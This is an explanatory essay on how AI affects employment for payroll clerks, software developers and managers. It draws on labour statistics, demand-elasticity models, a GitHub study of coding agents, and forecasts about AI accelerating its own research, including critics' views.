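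Atkinson and Yamco, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, checked an earlier version of the payroll study against the public household survey in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. That version had found a 13 percent decline. They looked at people aged 20 to 24 and divided occupations into three groups. The employment share of the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative fall of about 5 percent. This is a much smaller effect, though the ages and groups differ from those in the payroll study.

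The most common jobs in Atkinson and Yamco's most exposed group are shop supervisors, secretaries and customer service representatives. In the national data, young people in highly exposed jobs are more likely to work in customer service than to be computer science graduates, who are the usual subject of news stories about young people and AI.

### Why unemployment hasn't risen

Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Using the same household survey, it compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30 percent with none. The difference between their unemployment rates has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a doubling from 3 to 6 percent among exposed workers, similar to the doubling of the national rate in the 2007–2009 recession.

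This result is good evidence against mass layoffs, but it is compatible with the payroll study. The household survey records an unemployed person's last job, not the job the person wants. Atkinson and Yamco give the example of a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job because of AI. The survey would never count that graduate as an unemployed programmer. Similarly, if the freight company had meant to hire a graduate to replace Ruth's retired colleague, and that graduate now works in a coffee shop instead, the country would have one fewer payroll clerk but no additional unemployed payroll clerk.

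Anthropic also looked at hiring. About 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an unexposed occupation each month, and that hasn't changed. The share who start one in a highly exposed occupation has dropped by about half a percentage point. The average drop since ChatGPT's release is 14 percent, which is barely statistically significant, and Anthropic found no drop among people over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

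Atkinson and Yamco found the same thing using a different method. Young people in exposed jobs weren't losing them more often, and unemployed people who had worked in exposed jobs were finding work at about the same rate as others. The change was among people entering the labor force, who had become less likely to go straight into an exposed job. If all the young workers missing from exposed jobs had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

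### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, according to a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group cofounded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report says of the missing workers, "They're not being hired in the first place."

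About 700,000 of the missing 1.5 million jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. Employers would have created the other 800,000 if the old trend had continued. Over the same period, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

Small changes in the assumed trend growth rate would move the gap by hundreds of thousands of jobs. The years from 2005 to 2019 include a long boom in technology and business services that might have ended anyway. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring as possible causes of the gap besides AI.

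The figure also doesn't separate clerks from managers or developers. The Burning Glass Institute's February summary, *Rough time for office workers* (2026), counted finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services as the core white-collar sectors. If the November report did something similar, it counted everyone who works for a bank or a software company, whatever their job, and left out payroll clerks at hospitals. Its evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, and it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

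### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects clerks to lose jobs between 2025 and 2035 and at least parts of the other two groups to gain them. It projects that office and administrative support will shrink by 4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs, more than any other occupational group. It projects growth of 3.5 percent for all employment, 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations, and 10 percent for software developers and testers.

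That is lower than the Bureau's previous projection for developers, which O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives as 16 percent growth from 2024 to 2034, from 1,693,800 jobs to 1,961,400. The older projection leaves out testers, which may account for part of the difference.

The clearest projection for managers covers only medical and health services managers, whose jobs should grow by 24.2 percent, or 155,100, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade*. *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), also projects growth in management jobs, and a decline in office support. Neither projection separates middle managers from other managers, so a hospital system could hire hundreds of clinic managers and remove the layer above them without contradicting either.

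The Bureau warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than the historical pace that all these projections assume. Because the method assumes full employment, an equal rise in productivity everywhere would not change the projected number of jobs in each occupation. But AI will probably raise productivity more in some industries than in others, and the Bureau says it has no data on how much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the Bureau does make some adjustments for AI in individual occupations, conservatively and where there is convincing evidence, and that most of the expected changes are in computing, the arts, business administration and law.

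Clerical jobs have recently been disappearing faster than the projected rate. Office support is projected to lose 752,100 jobs over ten years, but at the pace of the year to May 2025 it would lose that many in less than two. The Bureau expects customer service to lose 5 percent of its jobs by 2035, and it lost 4.8 percent in that one year.

Each year's count pools about three years of employer surveys, so the change from one count to the next is closer to an average yearly change over three years than to the change in a single year. This makes the decline look more like a trend than a one-year drop. The decline would have to slow sharply for the projection to be right.

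Anthropic points out that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little more accurate than extending past trends. The projection for clerks mostly extends the earlier decline in their jobs, so it is weak evidence of what AI will do.

### Who holds the clerical jobs

Women hold roughly 70 percent of full-time office support jobs, with about 8.6 million women and 3.8 million men working in them. The share is much higher in some occupations. More than 90 percent of medical records specialists are women, according to the New York Times article about back-office workers. Their job pays about $50,000 a year and usually doesn't require a degree, and many of them work from home, which suits mothers of young children. The median software developer earns $135,980 a year and typically needs a bachelor's degree.

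Averages for "exposed workers" obscure the differences between these clerks and better-paid workers. Anthropic found that workers in the most exposed quarter earn 47 percent more than workers with no exposure, are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, and are 16 percentage points more likely to be women. That quarter includes well-paid programmers and financial analysts as well as customer service representatives.

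Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, fears that AI will do to women without degrees what the loss of factories did to men without degrees. She expects many would find new jobs, but worse and less secure ones.

Office technology last displaced large numbers of women in the 1980s and 1990s, when secretarial jobs disappeared. Women went to college in record numbers, and many moved into better-paid careers. Eliza Forsythe, an economist at the University of Illinois who has studied that period, says the gains went to women with degrees, while those without did less well. The change took decades, and some of the careers women moved into, such as accounting and human resources, are now exposed to AI.

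Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs by the middle of the next decade, or from 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly firms automate. More than 70 percent of the declining jobs are in the bottom two-fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, sales and transportation. Only about one worker in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

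Office workers may also find it harder to move up if AI removes the customer service jobs that have led to better ones in human resources. Justin Heck, who has studied these careers with Mark Muro of Brookings, worries that employers would struggle to fill the better jobs a few years later.

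## Why might the work AI does best not lose the most jobs?

AI writes code better than it does clerical work, yet clerical jobs are disappearing while the number of people who code is still growing, though more slowly than before. One possible reason is that people want more software when it gets cheaper, whereas a firm only needs to issue so many paychecks. Another is that developers do much besides writing code, and that other work may become more valuable when AI writes the code. The second reason has some good evidence. The first is plausible, but economists have hardly measured it.

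### From productivity to jobs

Demand elasticity measures how much the quantity people buy rises when the price falls. If it is 0.3, a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.3 percent. If it is above 1, a price cut raises total spending, because the extra units sold more than make up for the lower price.

Suppose labor is an industry's only cost and customers get all the savings from AI. Let A be output per worker compared with before, and e the demand elasticity.

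1. Each worker produces A times as much, so the price falls to 1/A of what it was.
2. Customers buy A^e times as much.
3. Producing that takes A^e ÷ A times as many workers as before.

employment compared with before = A^(e − 1)

If AI raises output per worker by half, A is 1.5. With an elasticity of 0.3, employment falls to 1.5^(−0.7), or about 75 percent of its old level. With an elasticity of 1.5, it rises to 1.5^0.5, or about 122 percent.

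Firms often keep part of the savings. If a product that cost $100 to make and sold for $100 now costs $67 to make, a firm that passes on half of the savings charges about $83. Customers then buy less than they would at $67.

| Demand elasticity | Employment if customers get all the savings | Employment if they get half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 70% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 122% | 88% |
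| 2.5 | 184% | 105% |

Sharing the savings turns a 22 percent gain in jobs into a 12 percent loss. The same is true if customers get all the savings but labor is only half the cost, since the price again falls to $83. In either case, cheaper software would create jobs only if the elasticity of demand were above about 2.2, so slightly elastic demand would not be enough.

A bigger productivity gain makes employment rise more where demand is elastic and fall more where it is inelastic. Suppose AI could do 26 of Owen's 40 hours at the freight company, instead of 16, and only 16 of Ruth's. A developer would then do 40 ÷ 14, or 2.9, times as much work, and a payroll clerk 40 ÷ 24, or 1.7, times as much. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5 for software and 0.3 for payroll, and customers get all the savings, developers' jobs rise to 169 percent of their old level, even though AI does more of their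 work, while payroll jobs fall to 70 percent.

### Which elasticity fits payroll, and which fits software?

The 0.3 for payroll is a guess and may be too high. A firm with 200 employees has 200 people to pay, however little each paycheck costs to prepare. It might use the savings to pay people weekly or get better reports, but cheaper payroll won't lead it to hire more staff.

Demand for other back-office work could be more elastic. A café owner who does the books on Sunday nights might hire a bookkeeper who charged half as much. At Salesforce, AI handled far more support conversations than the drop in support cases, which suggests that people ask many more questions when asking is easy. Bank tellers, who count as office support in official statistics, are the best-known example. Cash machines took over part of their job but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them,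 and the number of tellers held up for many years.

The formula is harder to apply to managers, because nobody buys management by the unit. Managers at the state employment agencies used the time that computers saved them to do analysis they had neglected, so employers may want more management when it gets cheaper.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that demand for software is highly elastic. They contrast it with demand for food, where farm jobs collapsed as farms mechanized because people can eat only so much. The amount of software, however, has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code. Programming employment in the United States grew from almost nothing in 1950 to millions.

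This history shows that people found many new uses for software, but it doesn't give an elasticity, because computers also became cheaper and smaller over those decades and the internet arrived. Demand would have grown even if programmers had never become more productive. Crane and Soto, the Federal Reserve economists, leave open whether demand is elastic: "Ex ante it is not clear which world we live in." They think elastic demand is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. If so, coders' employment could suffer for several years before it benefits, so the current slowdown is compatible with either elastic or inelastic demand.

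One of the few measured elasticities in this area is for AI itself. Anthropic (2025) compared similar tasks that companies' software sends to Claude and found that companies used Claude only about 3 percent more for tasks that cost 10 percent less. Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary, and it is weak evidence about software or payroll because Claude is usually a small part of the finished product's cost. If Claude accounts for a twentieth of an app's cost, a 10 percent discount on Claude makes the app only half a percent cheaper.

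### Deciding, executing and delivering

The Jevons paradox occurs when making something cheaper to produce increases its total use. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed it with coal in 1865. Steele and Cruz point out that it creates jobs only if demand responds strongly to price and the workers are hard to replace with technology. If they are easy to replace, people buy more of the product but machines make it.

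Narayanan and Kapoor's case that developers are hard to replace rests on dividing their work into three layers:

- **Deciding** what to build, which includes framing the problem, writing the specification and planning.
- **Executing**, which means designing the program and writing the code.
- **Delivering**, which means testing the program, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and answering for it when it fails.

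They argue that AI has shrunk the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. To do the outer two, developers also have to understand the code and the business, which takes time even when AI has written every line.

How much this protects developers depends on how much of their time went to writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found estimates ranging from 9 to 61 percent. If AI wrote all the code instantly and nothing else changed, a developer who spent 9 percent of their time coding would get through 10 percent more work (1 ÷ 0.91), and one who spent 61 percent would get through about 2.6 times as much (1 ÷ 0.39).

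AI agents also create work for the people who supervise them. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI, says that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m. In a collection of recorded sessions with coding agents, programmers kept only 44 percent of the agents' code when they saved their changes. These programmers volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor give different reasons why the two outer layers, deciding and delivering, will last. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use it too, so it stops being an advantage and people move on to harder decisions. They argue that people will still be needed for delivery because AI is too unreliable for firms to ship important software that nobody has checked, and because law and social norms can keep people accountable even if AI improves. The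 second argument is partly a recommendation. A country could instead let firms ship software that only AI has checked, or firms could start doing so before anyone decides.

Programmers, who mostly implement other people's designs, fit the argument. Their number has been shrinking, and they earn much less than developers. If AI speeds up that decline, programmers, who have the highest observed exposure to AI, may well lose a larger share of their jobs than payroll clerks do, even as the much larger number of developers keeps growing.

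### What 100,000 developers released

The main evidence for the three layers is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the study, AI agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 percent, or about eightfold, but increased releases, meaning finished versions published for people to use, by only 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor pair the eightfold increase in code with a 30 percent increase in releases, but the 30 percent is for three generations of tools together, which multiplied lines of code by about 17.

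| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | All tools, including agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Saved changes | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Changes submitted for review | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Demirer and his coauthors compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who never visibly did and who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately. The figures cover the sixth and seventh months after adoption.

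Developers may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check, Demirer and his coauthors ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found 23 percent more saved changes. That is far less than 109 percent, so most of the increase in coding is probably real. The figures for releases are less certain because they cover only the minority of developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, and they vary by product. Claude Code users released 29 percent more, while OpenAI's Codex had close to zero effect on its users' releases.

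The study also estimates how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort, on a scale where 0 means not at all and values above 1 mean fairly easily. The estimate is 0.25. In the model behind it, code passes through five further stages on its way to a release, and the gain shrinks at each one:

gain at this stage = (0.75 × gain at the previous stage^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Applying the five-stage formula to that increase gives 9 percent more releases, close to the 10 percent the study measured. Even an unlimited amount of code would give only about 9.5 percent. On this model, faster code writing alone could add almost no more releases by 2022, when the autocomplete users in the study signed up.

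Demirer and colleagues treat the model as a rough guide. It assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, though a developer who saves ten hours of typing would probably spend some of them on reviewing. The agents also did better at the middle stages than the model predicts, because they organize changes and submit them for review. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product as AI improves. Their data on adopters end in December 2025, before the current AI models came out.

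The study also has some evidence on demand. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps still received about the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. New Android apps and Chrome extensions didn't bring more downloads either. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and many apps were already free, so cheaper development couldn't lower their price.

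Narayanan and Kapoor think business software has much more room to grow, because companies can still turn many manual processes into software. The GitHub study doesn't cover business software, so it doesn't test this claim. But much of the coding work is in business software. According to Crane and Soto, about 40 percent of coders work in computer systems design and related services, an industry made up largely of contractors who build software for other firms.

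### When every task has to go right

The work that AI leaves to people can become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If one bad step can ruin the whole result, a job's value depends on the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, not added up.

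Suppose a job has four essential tasks, and a worker spends ten hours a week on each and does each at a quality of 1. The job's output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over some of the tasks, also at a quality of 1, and the worker divides the 40 hours among the rest. In the model, doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality.

| Tasks AI does | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
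|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | none | none | 1 |

With three of the four tasks automated, the job would score 75 percent on an exposure measure, but the worker produces four times as much as before. A firm that replaced the worker with AI would lose three-quarters of that output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other like this.

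The example exaggerates the gain, since a developer who spends twice as long on a specification rarely makes it twice as good. Also, if one worker now produces what four did, the firm needs fewer workers unless it can sell a lot more. The theory explains why the remaining workers might be worth more, but it doesn't explain how many there will be.

Wages and the number of jobs can move in opposite directions. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes an accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping but still handles exceptions, problems and client calls. The job becomes harder and fewer people are qualified for it, so pay could rise while the number of clerks falls.

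### How the protection could end

In the table, a worker who spends the whole week on one task does it at a quality of 4. Once AI can do that task equally well, the firm loses nothing by letting the worker go. It may do so earlier if the worker's pay exceeds the value of the difference in quality.

Job losses could come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate in jumps even when AI improves smoothly, because automating one task changes how much the firm gains from automating the next. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, gives the example of a firm that can spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that need a person, the firm still has to pay that person's salary. The firm has much more reason to spend the money if the task is the last one left, because it then saves the whole salary.

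The newsletter concludes that jobs built around a few core tasks are most at risk, and it expresses more concern about truck drivers than management consultants. Simply counting tasks would make payroll clerks slightly safer than developers, since O*NET lists more tasks for clerks. But many of the clerks' tasks are steps in one process and use the same records, so an AI agent with access to the payroll system could take over most of them at once.

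Clerks could lose even the steps they do better than AI if AI does the steps around them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, some of which AI performs in unbroken runs. Suppose Ruth is better than AI at spotting odd overtime claims, but AI does the steps before and after that check. The freight company would have to pause the payroll run, send Ruth the file and wait for her answer, so it may decide that a slightly worse check by AI is cheaper. Actual AI use fits the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighboring ones.

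Developers could lose their protection in the same way. A reviewer who is the only person between two AI steps has an obvious role to automate. Agents can already submit changes for review by themselves, and the GitHub study contains no evidence that automation will stop there. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better AI won't take over deciding and delivering, but one of their reasons is a limit on what today's AI can do, its unreliability. Maintainers' rejections of AI-written code show that this limit still exists.

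### Clerks and managers also decide and deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor say their three layers apply to most knowledge work, so the layers don't explain well why developers would be safer than clerks. When a driver swaps shifts halfway through a holiday weekend, Ruth has to decide which pay rate applies. Software can then do the arithmetic, but Ruth has to explain the result to the driver, and the company is responsible if the tax return is wrong. A manager such as Lena who spends less time on schedules can spend more time on a difficult negotiation, which is one of Gans's examples.

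If clerks are more at risk, then, it must be because the outer layer of their work is thinner or demand for their work is less elastic. The freight company example assumes that AI leaves Ruth with less work than Owen, but no study has measured the two layers in both occupations by the same method. Gans thinks displacement in clerical work "may be more direct," but that much depends on whether AI takes over the expert or the routine parts of the work.

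### If AI fills the new jobs too

Even very elastic demand helps workers only if people do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers apply for jobs alongside people, so a growing firm can fill its new positions with either.

With an elasticity of 1.5, the formula above predicts more jobs, but in the simulation unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. Firms can't grow fast enough to create new positions for all the AI workers, so they use them to replace people they already employ. Unemployment rises by less than one point only when the elasticity is between 4 and 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, but firms that grow quickly can put AI in new positions and leave people in their old ones.

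The simulation uses a small invented economy, so its exact numbers mean little. But it shows how much the formula's optimistic results depend on the assumption that AI only makes workers faster. Few people would expect demand for payroll, or even for software, to have an elasticity of 4.

People in other jobs could also take the extra software work. If AI lets a lawyer build a tool for tracking contracts, demand for software rises but developers gain no work from it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen on a large scale, because people made the same prediction about the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL. They think the hard part has always been making good decisions about what to build, not the syntax. Spreadsheets are perhaps a better precedent, since millions of office workers use them for calculations that a programmer would once have written.

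### When customers have enough

Demand that is elastic today may not stay elastic. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) found from two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries that jobs at first grew alongside automation because demand was highly elastic. Once customers had most of what they wanted, further automation cut jobs. Broadwoven textile mills had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and about 16,000 in 2011. Some of the work went abroad, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen attributes most of manufacturing's decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

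When clothes get cheaper, people buy more of them until they have enough. Demand for software could follow the same pattern, and new apps that hardly anyone uses suggest that one part of the market may already be near that point. Business software could be far from it, because most freight companies and similar firms have lists of software they would build if they could afford to.

Textile jobs grew for a century or more before they fell. Software jobs might start falling sooner, because faster productivity gains use up unmet demand sooner. Mills became more productive gradually, while AI tools raised software releases by 30 percent within months of adoption.

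A product can also lose its customers directly to AI. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers asked each other technical questions, both laid off workers after people began asking chatbots instead. Cheaper software development did not help their developers.

### A cost to cut or a product to expand

Firms act on their own guesses about demand, which differ between the back office and software. If payroll gets a third cheaper, the freight company's customers won't notice, and the finance chief can keep the savings. If software gets a third cheaper, a company that sells it can add features, win customers from a rival or start a second product. This is why Choi's point about cost centers matters, since the finance chief looks for the fewest clerks the company can manage with, while the head of a software company looks for more things its developers could build.

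Whether AI leads to job losses depends on the firm as much as the occupation. A payroll bureau sells payroll services, so if it cuts its prices, it can take clients from other bureaus and hire more clerks, even while the total number of payroll clerks in the country falls. Much of a bank's software is a cost rather than a product, which may be why Commonwealth Bank has kept cutting technology jobs. Developers at companies that don't sell software are therefore less protected than those at companies that do, unless their employers have a long list of software they want built.

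Firms that want fewer employees can usually wait for people to leave. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale, and remove people who know how the work is done, including how to use AI on it. If 10 percent of clerks leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, 73 percent remain after three years, slightly fewer than the 75 percent in the first example. A call center that loses 30 percent of its staff a year would shrink by that much in less than a year. In the simulation with an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring eliminated 13 jobs and layoffs eliminated 8.6.

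Waiting also lets a firm change its mind. If the freight company finds that AI can't run its payroll, it can advertise the empty post again.

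## Would automating software engineering bring the rest of office work with it?

Researchers score payroll and programming as separate kinds of work, but a company automates payroll by buying or writing software. If AI makes programming cheaper, it also makes office automation cheaper, so progress in software could lead to clerks losing their jobs before developers do. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and every other office job soon afterward. Skeptics expect offices to change slowly however good AI gets.

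### A task too small to automate

Drivers at the freight company earn extra pay when a customer keeps them waiting more than two hours at a loading dock. The dispatchers record the waiting times in their own system. Every week Ruth spends three hours copying those times into the payroll system and working out what the company owes each driver. A small program could save her 2.5 of those hours, worth $4,550 a year at $35 an hour.

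Owen could write the program, and his time costs the company $90 an hour. Here are invented figures for the project with and without a coding agent.

| | Without AI | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the pay rules from Ruth and the dispatchers | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Getting access to the payroll system | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Writing the code | 110 hours | 15 hours |
| Testing it on old pay records | 30 hours | 30 hours |
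| Cost of building it | $18,000 | $9,450 |
| Upkeep per year | $2,700 | $900 |
| Time to earn back the cost | 9.7 years | 2.6 years |

Sensible finance chiefs probably wouldn't wait almost ten years to get $18,000 back, because the company might well replace its payroll system before then, but many would accept a wait of 2.6 years.

The agent cuts the time spent writing code by 86 percent but the cost of the project by less than half. Even if the code were free, the other 90 hours of work would cost $8,100. The next project would be cheaper because Owen would already have access to the payroll system. It would take 75 hours, and if it saved as much as this one, it would pay for itself in under two years.

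Sixteen programs like this would save 40 hours a week, which is one clerk's job. Owen would need about 1,230 hours to build them, or roughly seven months of full-time work, and then 160 hours a year to maintain them. Cheaper programming would therefore permanently replace a clerk's job with mostly temporary work for a developer.

The developer's gain depends on who builds the programs. In Stinebrickner-Kauffman's 2025 interviews, the people who reported the biggest productivity gains were non-engineers who knew just enough about code to direct an AI and judge the result. If the payroll supervisor can build the tool, Owen gets no extra work, and Ruth's hours still disappear.

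Companies are already building more of their own software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Of those surveyed, 32 percent said their organizations had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Among those at technology companies, the figure was 41 percent. This is good evidence that in-house software has become cheaper, but weaker evidence that firms are automating work that people used to do by hand, because a company that builds its own expense tracker instead of buying one may not have replaced any clerks.

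### From AI research to every other job

The program for waiting times needs only today's AI. A stronger argument starts from programming and research inside AI companies, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, accepted it in November. Earlier in the year, he would have said that AI that outperforms people at everything was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030.

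The argument has four steps, some of which come from a reply to critics, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026):

1. AI improves fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics it went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.
2. Much of AI research is checkable too. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.
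3. Better methods tend to work everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.
4. AI that does research well could therefore fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year, and that progress would make AI better at most other jobs as well.

Patel calls the idea that current models can do all office work "totally wrong." They can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do the job of Patel's video editor. On this view, AI automates software and AI research first, and the rest of office work perhaps a year later.

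The third step is probably the weakest for clerical work. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work for AI companies is turning vague goals into measurable ones and building the data and practice tasks for them. Patel replied with a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the improvement than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields.

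Filtering is a reasonable answer for text from the internet, but it can't supply the private records that would teach AI how a payroll office handles a disputed bonus.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It looked at internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI probably accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

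The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

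Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude model rate how automated each kind was. Anthropic therefore relied on AI to rate AI, as economists did with exposure scores.

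The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's two main figures imply about the same speed-up if the 80 percent credited to AI is a share of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November under even the group's most aggressive model.

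Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They used several methods to estimate the date, including these four:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent progress continuing in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The trend in Anthropic's figures for automated research | late 2027 |
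| The trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right, software engineering would be automated months before the rest of office work.

The methods agree more closely than independent ones would, because at least two of them start from figures about Anthropic. If METR's figure of 1.4 is nearer the truth than 2, the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts hardly changed in August, then jumped forward again in November.

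### Replacing the best researchers is not the end of software jobs

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would prefer, which makes them easy to misread. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the first, the Automated Coder, as existing when the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The later Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

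A company can use both people and AI, so it doesn't have to make either choice. Suppose an AI company has 100 engineers, and one unit of output is what one engineer builds in a month without AI.

| | Output per month |
|---|---|
| 100 engineers without AI | 100 |
| AI without engineers | 120 |
| 100 engineers with AI | 400 |

This company has reached the Automated Coder milestone, because 120 is more than 100. But firing its engineers would cut its output from 400 to 120. It might even hire more engineers. Their jobs are in danger only when AI alone produces almost as much as AI and the engineers together, or when the difference is worth less than their pay.

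An AI company can also automate software work unusually easily, because it can measure whether a new model is better than the old one. Owen's employer has no such test for whether a scheduling program suits its dispatchers. The lack of a test would protect him only briefly if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, because AI that outperforms experts at virtually every task would also be better at finding out what the dispatchers need.

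### Why others expect it to take longer

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI will keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The experiment tested only the agents of 2026, while Patel's argument is about later ones.

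Their other objection would hold even if AI became an excellent researcher. They expect people and organizations to set the pace of change, because new capabilities have to pass through institutions. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat this delay as permanent, because they say the next step is to ask whether trials could be faster.

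In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether AI researchers with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data could keep finding improvements for long enough to produce an explosion. The GitHub study found a similar limit in ordinary software, where far more code led to few extra releases. Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert through such an explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

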